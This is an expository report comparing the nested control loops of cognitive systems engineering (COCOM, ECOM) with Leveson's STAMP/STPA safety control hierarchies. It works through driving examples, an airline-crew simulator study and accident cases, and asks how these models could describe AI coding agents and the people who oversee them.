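# Nested operator control loops and STAMP safety control structures compared as models of organisations, operators and AI agents

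## Control, feedback and hierarchy in people and machines

Two schools of safety research describe people and machines as control systems. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who originated the field of cognitive systems engineering, treat an operator and their machines as one unit that runs several control loops at once. Hollnagel's two models of those loops are called COCOM and ECOM. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a set of constraints that a hierarchy of controllers has to enforce. Her model of accidents is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and she built the hazard analysis STPA on it.

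An AI agent is a language model with tools and a goal, which takes many steps between human instructions. When an agent writes software, it changes the code, the user steers it, developers decide what it may do, and the company that employs the developers sets their budget and policy. All four control something, so it is unclear in both models whether to draw the whole as a single unit with several loops inside it or as a hierarchy of separate controllers, each answerable to the one above. Most current models of people and automation do not address this question because they pair one person with one machine. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) starts from this limitation.

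### Feedback, feedforward and delay

A controller is a person, team, program or AI agent that acts on something, called the controlled process, to keep it in a desired state. The controlled process may itself be a controller. For example, when a user steers an AI agent that edits code, the agent is both a controlled process and a controller.

Suppose a driver wants to hold a car at 90 kilometres an hour. The driver is the controller and the car's motion is the controlled process. Hills and headwinds disturb the speed, the speedometer shows the result, and the driver presses or eases the accelerator to correct it. Acting on what one has observed is called feedback. Simple cruise control uses only feedback, so when the car starts up a hill, the engine gets more fuel only after the speed has dropped, say to 87. Feedback can handle unforeseen disturbances because it responds to the error whatever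 the cause, but it cannot act until there is an error.

A driver who sees a hill coming can press the pedal before the slope begins. This is feedforward control, or acting on what one expects. It can keep the speed from dropping at all, but it goes wrong when the expectation is wrong. If the hill is shallower than it looked, the car speeds up to 95 and the driver finds out from the speedometer. Feedforward therefore needs feedback to correct its errors, and most skilled control uses both.

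Each of these corrections takes time. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) separates three sources of delay: the engine takes a moment to respond to the pedal (dead time), the car then needs several seconds to gain speed (a time constant), and the driver looks at the speedometer only now and then (feedback delay). At 90 kilometres an hour a car covers 25 metres a second, so a driver who glances down every four seconds travels 100 metres between readings, and a one-second gust is over before that loop can respond. Delay can also turn a correction into a new disturbance. A driver who presses harder because nothing seems to have happened yet will overshoot, then brake too much. Controllers with long delays have to rely on feedforward, and therefore on how accurate their expectations are.

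### What a controller needs

Leveson's four conditions for control are that the controller has a goal, can affect the process, can observe its state, and has or contains a model of it. For the driver, these are the target speed of 90 kilometres an hour, the pedal, the speedometer, and some idea of what the pedal does to this car on this road.

Leveson traces many accidents to errors in the controller's model of the process. The software that controlled the Mars Polar Lander's descent engines treated sensor noise as a sign of touchdown and shut the engines down while the spacecraft was still in the air. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring because he believed that the car deck doors were shut. Both actions would have been right if the controller's model had matched the actual state of the process.

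Poor feedback can give an operator a false picture of the system. Leveson describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. An operator commanded the first valve to open, and the indicator lights came on. The designers had wired the lights to show only that power had reached the valve, which had not opened. Believing it was open, the operator did not open the backup, and the system exploded. An earlier probabilistic assessment had correctly rated the chance of both valves failing together as low, but it did not include the wiring of the lights.

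Hollnagel and Woods also hold that control requires a good model of the thing under control. *Cognitive systems* (Bade, 2008), a review of their books, quotes their 2005 argument from this principle that people can adapt to one another in conversation because they are good models of each other, whereas machines are poor models of their users. They concluded that interfaces which adapt to the user will work only in narrow, well-understood settings. The principle has held up better than this forecast, which language models have at least put in doubt.

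To cancel every disturbance, a controller also needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), formulated this as the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956).

A controller that responds in the same way to two different disturbances gets two different results, and at most one of them can be exactly the one wanted. Suppose that eight combinations of wind and slope can push a car off its speed and line, each needing its own correction, and that an automatic system has four corrections available. Each correction has to serve two disturbances on average, so at least two different outcomes remain however the system assigns them. The minimum is still two with five, six or seven corrections, and only with eight can the system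 bring every case back to the same result.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the website Principia Cybernetica Web, gives the general rule as an inequality:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the responses, V(E) that of the outcomes, and K the variety that passive buffering absorbs. In base-2 logarithms, the example gives 3 − 2 = 1, which means two outcomes. If the car's suspension halves the number of disturbances that differ in their effect, K is 1 and four corrections are enough.

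A system's responses are useful only if it has the information to choose among them. Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) ties his law to Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove. In the car example, a system with eight corrections but a sensor that distinguishes only four kinds of disturbance does no better than a system with four corrections.

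The status of this law is disputed. Principia Cybernetica Web itself notes that a bacterium copes with an environment full of different foods and poisons using only two actions, raising or lowering the rate of its random movements. *The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that designers who take it for an empirical truth may miss options. Dewhurst seems right about the logic. The law follows by arithmetic once one assumes that each disturbance needs its own response, but one has to find out whether a given process fits that assumption. Counting responses is still useful as a prompt for designers. For example, someone who can only approve or reject an AI agent's changes has two responses, however many ways a change can be wrong.

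### The joint cognitive system

In the passage that Bade quotes, Hollnagel and Woods describe a tool that works as an extension of the body. It supplements the variety of an operator who has too little, and the two together control the process better. The relief valve's indicator light was the other kind of tool they describe, an interpreter that stands between the operator and the process, so that the operator's understanding comes to depend on what the display shows.

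Hollnagel and Woods define a cognitive system as one that can change its behaviour based on experience to hold off disorder ("anti-entropic ends"). A joint cognitive system is people and machines treated as one unit because together they keep a process under control. In *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter classes a person alone as a cognitive system but not a joint one, while a person with an artefact, or a group of two or more people, is a joint cognitive system. Organisations also count as cognitive systems. A system's boundary depends on its purpose and the focus of the analysis, and Baxter insists that the analyst state it explicitly.

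The best early argument for studying the joint system of person and machine, rather than the person, the machine and the interface in turn, is in *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods's 1985 article about the expert systems of the day. Woods imagines a computer consultant whose builders judge it by whether its answers are usually correct. The user starts the session and supplies the data the machine asks for, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. On Woods's analysis, the builders have made a joint system in which the human fetches data and filters out the machine's bad answers, though they think they have made an expert with an interface.

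Woods finds two faults in having a user filter a machine's answers. First, the user is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the answer, so the user is likely either to always find grounds for rejecting it or to stop exercising judgement. Second, filtering takes expertise, which people acquire by doing the work that the machine now does. He quotes an account of circuit design software that does the whole layout except for five unconnected wires, then leaves those to an engineer who has no idea why the program placed things as it did and must think the problem through from the beginning. People who review code written by AI agents face a similar problem.

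Woods's claim that a person and a machine consultant together may do worse than the machine alone draws on mathematical models of two decision makers in series, in which a person judges the output of an automated first stage. In those models, the value of the machine's evidence falls quickly if the machine is biased towards or against reporting certain events, even when it is good at detecting them. The models give the claim some support, but the consultant is hypothetical, and Woods concedes that researchers knew very little about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. The firmer conclusion is that when the pair does the work, a score for the machine alone does not show how well the work will go.

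Norros and Salo (2009) point out in *Design of joint systems* that the unity of human and technology was not new when cognitive systems engineering took it up. The definition also does not specify who may overrule whom. Under it, an analyst must put the user and the coding agent in one unit when they control the code together, and could add the developers and the company.

### Where the two schools come from

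In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) criticised studies of man-machine systems for dealing mainly with the physical and physiological side. They also objected to psychology's information-processing view, in which a person receives a signal, processes it and responds. Hollnagel and Lind argued that neither control theory nor human factors could handle the complexity of the newest systems, and proposed combining such disciplines with systems theory, cybernetics or artificial intelligence.

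Hollnagel took the loop, requisite variety and the need for a model from cybernetics. To describe the person inside the loop, he drew on the perceptual cycle that the psychologist Ulric Neisser published in 1976. Plant, in *The Perceptual Cycle Model of Decision Making*, explains it as a circle between schemas, which are mental templates built from experience, and information in the world. A situation triggers a schema, the schema leads the person to anticipate certain information, and what the person then finds feeds back into the schema. People therefore search for information as much as they receive it. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues used Hollnagel's models in 2026 to analyse airline crews in a simulator. Their paper, *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, describes COCOM's version of the circle as a cycle of understanding, action and event. Because expectation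 is already part of the cycle, the model can easily include feedforward. Ergonomists had applied Neisser's cycle to road, rail and aviation work before anyone examined its validity, which *The process of processing* set out to do with interviews about critical decisions in the cockpit.

Leveson's approach draws on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer at Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Rasmussen recounts how his group began by designing control and safety systems for industrial plants. Accident records led them to study operators' displays and errors, then the people who prepare operators' work, then managers, and finally the law. Combining the models from each discipline did not produce a model of the whole system, partly because people adapted to local safety improvements in ways that cancelled them out. So the group returned to control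 theory and applied it to the whole system. Rasmussen's diagram runs from government down through regulators and associations, company, management and staff to the hazardous process. Laws, regulations, policies and plans pass down through these levels, and logs, incident reports and reviews pass up.

Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than management structures, and that legislation lagged further still, so a plant may have changed by the time a rule reaches it. He also argued that competition pushes everyone in the hierarchy towards the edge of safe practice. His example is the capsizing of the *Herald* at Zeebrügge. The captain's false belief about the doors came last, after people responsible for ship design, harbours, cargo, passengers and schedules had each saved time or money locally without being able to see how their choices would combine.

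Leveson adopted Rasmussen's hierarchy but changed its contents. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes an earlier paper of hers that cites Rasmussen for dividing organisations into levels with control processes between them. She objects that the later version, by Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, still has a chain of events with a root cause at each level, concentrates on operations and treats design as an input. STAMP replaces the chains with constraints that each level imposes on the one below, and adds a hierarchy for development beside the one for operations. She supports this with a remark by the systems theorist Peter Checkland that any account of control needs at least two levels, with the upper one imposing constraints on the lower.

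### Layer and level

Diagrams of nested loops and ranked controllers look alike because both show stacked boxes joined by arrows, so this report uses different terms for the two. A layer is one of the loops in ECOM or a similar nested-loop model. A level is a rank in a STAMP control structure or in Rasmussen's hierarchy. A driver who steers, watches the traffic ahead and decides on a route is working on several layers at once. The haulage firm that sets the driver's delivery schedule is on a different level from the driver.

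## COCOM and ECOM: an operator's control as nested loops

COCOM, the Contextual Control Model, is a single control loop with four labels for the quality of control. ECOM, the Extended Control Model, is four such loops running at once, each with its own pace and mix of feedback and feedforward. In both models the controller is the joint cognitive system, so a steering correction belongs to the same loop whether the driver or a lane-keeping system makes it.

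### The COCOM cycle

The cycle runs from understanding to action to event, and back to understanding. Suppose a driver leaves home at 8.00 for a hospital appointment at 9.00, 60 kilometres away. The driver's understanding is that the main road is open and that the trip will take 45 minutes at 80 kilometres an hour. The driver acts on this by taking the main road. At 8.15 the driver sees a sign that a fallen tree has closed the road beyond the next junction. This event changes the driver's understanding, which leads to a different action.

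The driver did not contribute to the event in this case, but drivers do contribute to many events. In the version of the cycle that Woltjer and colleagues adapted for the cockpit, the crew's actions and outside disturbances both affect the flight, and the crew sees only the combined result. Pilots who notice their airspeed falling have to work out whether they caused it by reducing thrust or whether the wind did. They can therefore misunderstand the situation even when every instrument is accurate.

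A driver who heard about the tree on the radio can use feedforward. The driver expects a closure, looks out for the sign and may turn off before reaching it.

### Four control modes

Two drivers can go through this cycle equally often but control the journey very differently. COCOM describes the difference with four control modes. The table's criteria come from Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 book *Joint Cognitive Systems*, as Woltjer and colleagues summarise them.

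| Control mode | Number of goals | Time that seems available | Evaluation of outcomes | Basis for choosing actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

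At the closed road, a driver in the strategic mode compares two detours for distance and likely traffic, checks the fuel, and considers warning the hospital. A driver in the tactical mode follows the diversion signs because that worked the last time. In the opportunistic mode, the driver turns off where the car in front does. In the scrambled mode, the driver brakes late and swings into the first gap, thinking only of getting off the road.

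The time criterion concerns how much time the controller believes there is. Controllers can also change how much time they actually have, as a driver does by pulling into a lay-by to look at a map. The mode therefore depends on the controller as well as on circumstances.

Hollnagel also predicted that people move through the modes in order, from strategic through tactical and opportunistic to scrambled as control gets worse, and back the same way as it improves. *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model* (Stanton, 2001) reported an experiment in which teams ran a simulated energy distribution system. Observers could reliably sort the teams' behaviour into the four modes, the modes distinguished the experimental conditions, and the teams moved between modes in the predicted order. This is good evidence that observers can apply the labels, but it does not show that the modes are four distinct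 states, since bands on a single scale would produce the same order.

### The four layers of ECOM

*A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) described driving with the same four loops two years before Hollnagel and Woods set out ECOM in a book. The model came from a project at the car maker Saab, which needed a way to describe cars that share the driving with the driver.

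Hollnagel and colleagues were criticising an older type of model that ranks the tasks of driving. John Michon's 1985 version has strategic tasks (planning), tactical tasks (manoeuvring) and operational tasks (steering and speed), and Michon asked for a mechanism that would switch control between ranks at the right moment. Hollnagel and colleagues object that this puts control at only one rank at a time, whereas a driver can keep the car in its lane and overtake a lorry while thinking about fuel and arrival time. They make the same objection to Rasmussen's division of behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. Michon's "strategic" and "tactical" name kinds of task, whereas COCOM's describe how well someone is controlling, so a driver can plan a route in COCOM's scrambled mode.

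Tracking, the innermost layer, keeps the car's speed, lane position and distance from the car in front where they should be. It is pure feedback control, with continuous corrections that each last less than a second. Skilled drivers give it no conscious attention. Hollnagel and colleagues rate its scope for automation as high.

Regulating sets the values that tracking maintains, such as a target speed or a position relative to other vehicles. One manoeuvre, such as overtaking, can involve several tracking loops. Regulating relies mostly on feedback, with some anticipation. It takes between a second and a minute, occurs very often in town and less often in the country, and demands a lot of attention when the manoeuvre is uncommon. Machines can do a moderate share of it.

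In the monitoring layer, the driver keeps track of the car's location, condition and fuel, as well as road signs and traffic. Monitoring produces the plans that regulating and tracking carry out, and it combines feedback and feedforward. The driver checks the car itself at regular intervals, which takes little attention, but watches traffic and hazards continuously, which takes a lot. An episode of monitoring lasts from ten minutes to the whole journey.

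Targeting sets the destination and the criteria for the drive, such as arriving by nine or avoiding motorways. It is feedforward control. It happens rarely, mostly before the journey, and takes a few minutes of concentration. The driver judges progress towards the goal loosely, for instance by estimating the distance left. When the driver does this regularly, Hollnagel and colleagues count it as monitoring. Otherwise something has to trigger it, such as a landmark or sudden unease about where one is. In 2003, Hollnagel and colleagues rated the scope for automating both monitoring and targeting as low, but satellite navigation with live traffic data has since weakened that judgement.

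Hollnagel and colleagues offer these values as functional characteristics and give no measurements for them. The values also describe driving, so an analyst of an operating theatre or a software team would need new ones. The type of control changes steadily from the innermost layer to the outermost, from pure feedback in tracking to feedforward in targeting. The layers don't run in order from fast to slow, though diagrams of nested loops tend to suggest they do. Targeting, the outermost layer, takes minutes, while monitoring can take hours.

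### A journey with a blocked road

Goals and observations connect the layers. Goals mostly pass inwards, from targeting to tracking, and observations mostly pass outwards.

Before leaving, the driver sets the goal of arriving by 9.00, which belongs to the targeting layer. On the monitoring layer this becomes a plan to take the main road, with 15 minutes to spare. On the regulating layer the plan becomes a speed of 80 kilometres an hour and a two-second gap behind the lorry ahead. On the tracking layer the driver holds those values with small movements of the wheel and pedals.

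The driver reads the closure sign at 8.15, after 20 kilometres. Reading the sign is part of monitoring, and it makes the driver drop the plan but keep the goal. The driver works out a detour of 45 kilometres on country roads, which at 60 kilometres an hour means arriving at 9.00. The new plan changes the inner layers, because the target speed drops from 80 to 60 and the steering has to follow tighter bends. While thinking about the route, the driver still has to keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the lorry. Hollnagel and colleagues said that a model with one active rank at a time cannot represent this overlap.

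At 8.30 the driver comes up behind a tractor doing 30 km/h. At first this involves only tracking and regulating, as the driver slows, holds a gap, and looks for a place to overtake. If the tractor stays in front for ten kilometres, that stretch will take 20 minutes instead of ten, and the driver will arrive at 9.10. Once the driver works this out, the problem on the regulating layer becomes an observation on the monitoring layer. No available route now gets to the hospital by 9.00, so the observation passes to targeting, where the driver can change the goal by stopping to ring for a later slot.

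The choice made there affects the inner layers. A driver with a new appointment at 9.30 has no reason to overtake and can leave a longer gap, while one who keeps to 9.00 will accept a shorter stretch of clear road for overtaking. Hollnagel and colleagues cite this spread between layers as an advantage of their model, in which a new destination or arrival time set on the outermost layer can lead to riskier manoeuvres. Disturbances also spread outwards. If an active safety system brakes the car by itself, the driver has to adjust on the regulating layer, and a large enough disturbance reaches the monitoring layer.

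Control can fail on one layer while the others work well. A driver who concentrates on getting past the tractor may steer perfectly and judge every gap correctly, yet never recalculate the arrival time. According to Hollnagel and colleagues, the joint system has to be in control on all layers at the same time.

If a navigation app had rerouted the car around the fallen tree at 8.05, the app would have done the monitoring. The diagram would look the same, because its loops belong to the driver and the car together. ECOM can show who or what performs a function at a given moment, but it is not mainly about how control passes between them. Lundberg has since proposed the Joint Control Framework for episodes in which control may pass between people and machines.

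ECOM has four layers, but Hollnagel and Woods, quoted by Woltjer and colleagues, say that only the assumption of several layers is crucial to the approach, not the specific number. An analyst may split planning in two or merge regulating with tracking if the work suggests it. This makes the model easy to fit to new kinds of work, but two studies that report on "the monitoring layer" may define its boundaries differently.

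### Airline crews and unexpected events

Woltjer and colleagues applied both models to professional pilots in a full-flight simulator at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. To their knowledge, no one had applied ECOM to a cockpit on this scale before. They used data from 22 crews, 12 flying a simulated Boeing 747 and 10 a simulated Airbus A330. As far as possible, each crew was a captain and a first officer from the same airline.

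The 747 crews were finishing a long-haul flight when three things went wrong. First, a shift in the wind disrupted the approach, and poor visibility helped force every crew to abandon the landing and climb away. The autopilot then stopped following the heading the crew had set, a subtle failure that called for manual flying. Finally, a bird strike stopped engine 1 and damaged engines 3 and 4, which surged and stalled until the crew reduced their thrust. The crews could either return to the airfield at once or stabilise the aircraft and diagnose the damage first.

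To analyse the recordings with ECOM, the researchers had to decide what each layer means in a cockpit. Three raters developed the coding scheme on data from two crews. One had a background in aeronautical engineering and human factors, and the other two in human factors and cognitive systems engineering. They tried three and five layers before settling on four, and revised the scheme until they agreed fully when applying it to the other crews. Considering a different runway or airport counts as targeting. Replanning the flight path or deciding which checklist is due counts as monitoring. Regulating includes setting a heading or altitude for the autopilot and carrying out a procedure. Moving the thrust levers counts as tracking, as does the autopilot's operation of the flight controls.

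Two of the raters also assigned COCOM control modes to each phase of the flight. They used three of the four criteria and largely set aside the fourth, the number of goals, because they found it too hard to define in practice.

Separately, three industry experts rated each crew against a list of actions they expected a good crew to take. The rating is the percentage of the list the crew carried out. The list had seven items for handling the engines after the bird strike and eight for the second approach. The table shows the control modes and ratings for the nine 747 crews that Woltjer and colleagues analysed in detail. "Some" marks a secondary tendency, and "to" marks a change during the phase.

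| Crew | Mode, engines | Rating, engines | Mode, second approach | Rating, second approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tactical | 57% | Tactical | 63% |
| 2 | Opportunistic, some tactical | 29% | Opportunistic, some tactical | 63% |
| 4 | Opportunistic to scrambled | 43% | Opportunistic, some scrambled | 0% |
| 5 | Scrambled and opportunistic | 29% | Tactical, some opportunistic | 38% |
| 6 | Tactical and strategic | 71% | Strategic and tactical | 75% |
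| 8 | Opportunistic | 57% | Tactical, some opportunistic | 50% |
| 10 | Strategic, some tactical | 57% | Strategic to tactical | 75% |
| 11 | Opportunistic | 29% | Tactical to strategic | 75% |
| 12 | Opportunistic to scrambled | 14% | Scrambled, some opportunistic | 13% |

Crews in the higher modes generally got better ratings. The three that handled the engines mainly tactically or strategically scored 57, 57 and 71 per cent, and of the other six, only crew 8 did as well as any of them. Crew 8 acted quickly on the engines with little discussion. The opportunistic mode may have been enough because most of the expected actions at that point were prompt and standard.

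The better crews also made time, for instance by taking longer before the second approach so that they could run their procedures. Crew 12 instead turned in early for the landing, which left it too little time to evaluate anything. Woltjer and colleagues class this shortage of time as self-created.

Crew 11 is hard to fit into COCOM because its control of the engines was opportunistic while its control of the approach moved from tactical to strategic, and the two tasks overlapped for much of the time. If both codings are right, a mode describes a crew's control of one task, and a single label for the whole joint system at a given moment would hide the difference between tasks.

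Using ECOM coding, Woltjer and colleagues found that the better-rated crews, those in the higher modes, moved more often and more regularly between the layers. Typically a checklist or procedure came up on the monitoring layer, the pilots discussed it and made a decision on the regulating layer, and then one of them carried it out. What they observed as a result fed back to the outer layers, and from time to time they returned to targeting to check whether their intended runway was still the right one. The researchers labelled the engine handling of crews 1 and 6 "Evaluation, action, evaluation, action", with a recap at the end for crew 6.

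The weaker crews failed to connect the layers of control. Crew 5 discussed the engines for so long without deciding anything that too little time was left to act. Woltjer and colleagues call this pattern "Discussion and inaction". Other crews acted without evaluating, so their observations of the engines and the flight path never changed the plan.

Woltjer and colleagues are cautious about the link between control mode and rating. To plot the modes against the ratings, they gave each mode a value from 1 (scrambled) to 4 (strategic), with fractions for mixed cases, but they say the plot is only a visualisation. They ran no statistical test because neither scale has equal steps. They chose the nine crews from near the bottom and the top of the ratings, partly to save analysis time, and leaving out the middle makes a trend look clearer than it would across all 12.

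The experts' list for the second approach overlaps with COCOM's criteria for the modes. It includes reviewing the aircraft's status and options, asking air traffic control about weather and runways, and discussing how to manage the aircraft's energy. A crew that does these things has, by those criteria, evaluated in detail and acted on plans. Some of the agreement is therefore built in, even though the researchers made the two assessments independently. The engine list overlaps less because it consists mostly of definite actions, such as reducing thrust on the surging engines and running two checklists. The link still appears there, so the engine task gives better evidence.

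### The second experiment

The A330 crews took off from Amsterdam with a line of thunderstorms approaching the airport. About nine minutes later the oil temperature in engine 2 began to rise, and if the crew did nothing, they got a warning to shut the engine down. Lightning then struck, causing a fault in the other engine's thrust lever and leaving the automatic thrust control working only in certain modes. The scenario's designers had invented the thrust control failure, and the aircraft's manuals did not cover it. The crews had to choose where to land. Amsterdam was more convenient for the airline, but the weather there was getting worse, and other airports had better weather.

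For this experiment, Woltjer and colleagues renamed the targeting layer "goal setting" and the monitoring layer "planning" to match the language of aviation, and sorted the activities on every layer into 12 types. They also picked out six of the experts' items that concerned anticipation, such as collecting weather reports for nearby airports. Their tables cover nine crews.

The four crews that scored four or more out of six on these items all landed in Brussels. Of the five that scored three or less, four landed in Amsterdam and one, crew 104, tried Amsterdam twice before diverting to Brussels. The high scorers gathered information early, thought about the rest of the flight, and decided in much less time. Some low scorers got stuck on short-term planning about the engines, the descent and the nearby weather, and discussed where to land only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the conditions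 surprised them again. The others decided quickly on very little information, such as the Amsterdam weather alone.

One of the six items is "Do not land at AMS" (Amsterdam), so the division by airport is partly a result of the scoring. Without that item, the four highest-scoring crews have three to five points out of five and the other five crews have two or three. The groups still differ, but they overlap at three points.

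Woltjer and colleagues also report that crews with higher expert scores did more goal setting and less regulating relative to their planning. When the crews are divided by anticipation score, the counts support only the finding on goal setting. The four high scorers averaged 0.24 goal-setting activities per planning activity, against 0.14 for the others. For regulating, the averages were 0.60 and 0.66, a negligible difference with so few crews, and the crew with the lowest ratio was a low scorer. The total number of activities is also a poor guide to a crew's score. Crew 104 had 200 coded activities, the most of any crew, and scored three out of six, while crew 106 had 28 and scored six.

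The researchers found these patterns only after several rounds of changes to their method, and they say openly that they refined it to answer their questions. When they split planning into short-term and long-term and plotted the two, they found no clear pattern, and then examined more closely how each crew reached its decision. Such refinement is normal in qualitative work, but a scheme adjusted to the crews it describes will fit them better than it would fit new ones. The data are confidential, so other researchers cannot recode the recordings to check.

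The study gives moderate support to the claim that good crews keep linking their immediate actions to their plans and goals, since the same finding appeared with two aircraft types and two quite different emergencies. It is much weaker evidence that moving between layers causes good performance, because a crew that understands its engines poorly would both score badly and get stuck. Woltjer and colleagues say that the ability to judge risks and time is closely linked to technical understanding.

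### A description without a list of hazards

An ECOM analysis produces a timeline of what the joint system did on each layer, and a COCOM analysis adds a judgement of how well it was in control. Neither model lists hazards or unsafe actions. In the A330 experiment, the timeline shows that some crews spent a long time on short-term planning and then landed at Amsterdam. The judgement that they should have landed elsewhere came from the industry experts.

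Hollnagel and colleagues define a driver and car as in control if unexpected conditions do not arise, or if the two together can avoid unwanted outcomes when they do. Someone still has to decide which outcomes are unwanted. Hollnagel (2024) restates Ashby's law of requisite variety in everyday terms, saying that control is lost when something happens that the controller cannot recognise or cannot respond to. An analyst can therefore ask of any event whether the controller could recognise it and whether the controller could respond. In the A330's thrust control failure, the crews could see that something was wrong but had no documented response. The analyst still needs some other way to choose which events to ask about.

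Members of the Saab project ran into this gap when they wanted to measure loss of control. They needed to know which deviations in driving to look for and how serious each one was. They took a classification of deviations from established methods of risk analysis, graded the deviations as mild, serious or severe, and linked them to things one can observe. They used ECOM to identify where in the driving each deviation belonged.

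The omission is partly deliberate. *The Human in Control* argues that judging performance as right or wrong makes sense only for systems whose designers can specify them completely, and that most combinations of people and technology cannot be specified this way. Woltjer and colleagues raise the same objection to the expert ratings in their own study, which show whether a crew took an expected action but not why. Hollnagel kept this view in later work, including FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which traces how ordinary variation in coupled functions adds up.

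The argument is convincing for a crew facing a failure that no manual covers. It is less convincing for the bird strike, because running engines 3 and 4 above their surge point was a mistake in any context, and an analyst could have written that down before the flight. For a designer, the layers are most useful for seeing where a change will have effects. Hollnagel and colleagues suggest assessing a new feature first on the layer it is meant for and then on the others. Adaptive cruise control, for example, takes over the tracking of speed and distance, so a designer following their advice would also ask whether drivers who no longer keep the gap themselves still notice, on the monitoring layer, that the traffic ahead is slowing down.

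## STAMP and STPA: safety as constraints enforced by controllers

In STPA, the people with a stake in a system first name the outcomes they want to avoid, which an ECOM timeline does not identify. Every later finding has to trace back to one of those outcomes. STPA applies STAMP, Leveson's model of why accidents happen. In STAMP, a loss occurs because controllers did not enforce some constraint on the system's behaviour, whether or not any part of the system broke. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) uses the same model to explain past accidents.

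STAMP has three parts: safety constraints, the hierarchical safety control structure that enforces them, and the process models that controllers act on.

### Safety constraints

A safety constraint is a condition that a system must meet to avoid losses. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and the pressure in a deep-water well must stay below a safe limit.

Leveson treats reliability as a property of a part and safety as a property of the whole system in its surroundings. A gun that fires whenever someone pulls the trigger is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but it is safe only in the desert. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks without knowing which plant it will go into, but must know the plant to judge whether the valve is safe.

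A system can therefore violate a constraint while all of its parts work. In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe a day when Washington state's car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars could not be driven off. A local rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off, and the motion of the ferry triggered it. The device, the cars and the ferries all worked as designed, so an analyst who only asked how each part might fail would have missed the problem.

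Designers derive constraints on a system's parts from a constraint on the whole system. In Leveson's example, the contents of a chemical reactor must stay below a certain temperature. The designers decide to cool them with a condenser, so water must flow into the condenser whenever catalyst flows into the reactor. If a computer controls the valves, its software must never leave the water valve shut while the catalyst valve is open. Each design decision produces a narrower constraint and makes some component responsible for it.

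The designers could instead fit a mechanical interlock, which stops the catalyst valve from opening while the water valve is shut. Leveson calls this a passive control, because it works by being there. Software is an active control, which has to detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs, and it can fail at any of these stages. Leveson accepts that active controls are often worth using despite this, since they weigh less, work over long distances and allow more functions.

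People's self-interest can also enforce a constraint. Leveson cites one explanation of the financial crisis of the late 2000s, in which investment banks lost this kind of control when they sold shares to the public. The risk passed to shareholders, who had little control over the people taking it.

### The hierarchical safety control structure

A safety control structure is a diagram of controllers and the processes they control. Arrows for control actions point down and arrows for feedback point up, so a controller's height on the page shows its authority. Most components are both controller and controlled process. In an airliner, for instance, the flight crew commands the automation, which commands the brakes.

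A downward arrow represents a command, which the recipient might not obey. Leveson and Thomas place air traffic control above pilots because it instructs them and manages the airspace. A pilot can force air traffic control to respond by declaring an emergency, and can refuse an instruction that would make the flight unsafe, but neither act gives the pilot authority over the airspace. Analysts sometimes mistake a command for feedback, and Leveson and Thomas say this usually does little harm. The analyst will not ask at first what happens if the command is late or missing, but will ask this later about the feedback.

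Leveson's generic structure describes a regulated American industry such as air transport. It has two parallel hierarchies, one for developing a system and one for operating it. The table lists the main ranks and what passes between adjacent ranks.

| Controller | Sends down | Gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Congress and other legislatures | Laws | Government reports, hearings, lobbying, news of accidents |
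| Regulators, industry and user associations, unions, insurers, courts | Regulations, standards, certification, penalties, case law | Certification information, change reports, incident reports, whistleblowers' accounts |
| Company management | Safety policy, standards, resources | Status reports, risk assessments, incident and operations reports |
| Development: project management | Safety standards | Hazard analyses, progress reports |
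| Development: designers | Safety constraints, test requirements | Test reports, review results |
| Operations: operations management | Work instructions | Problem reports, audit reports, change requests |
| Operations: human and automated controllers | Commands, through actuators | Readings, through sensors |

The physical process is at the bottom of the operations side. Each level adds detail to what it receives from the level above. A law may require companies to analyse hazards, company policy turns the requirement into a standard, and the designers choose the method and identify the constraints for their product. The level above may then have to approve the designers' procedures.

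The development side also has to tell the operations side what it assumed. In Leveson's example of a heart pacemaker, the engineers who analysed the hazards assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in a doctor's office while someone programmed the device. When doctors began fitting pacemakers to children, the assumption no longer held, and the controls based on it needed to be analysed again. To notice such a change, a manufacturer must have written down its assumptions and must hear from doctors about how they use the device. In Leveson's diagram, operating procedures and assumptions therefore go from the development hierarchy to the operations hierarchy, and problem reports and change requests go back.

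Delay affects a hierarchy just as it affects a driver. For example, a standard can take years to write. In Ontario, Canada, a water utility gets quick feedback about possible contamination by measuring the chlorine left in the water, and slower but more accurate feedback from laboratory samples. Utilities need both kinds of feedback. A common remedy for delay is to move responsibility down to a level that gets information sooner.

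The lower level then depends on good instructions prepared in advance. In 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The fighters' new jam-resistant radios sent signals that the helicopters' older sets could not receive. The pilots had orders to switch to ordinary transmission for certain types of aircraft, but the list of types left out the Black Hawk. The pilots could have reached the helicopters by radio if someone had told them to change mode, so this was a failure of feedforward from above.

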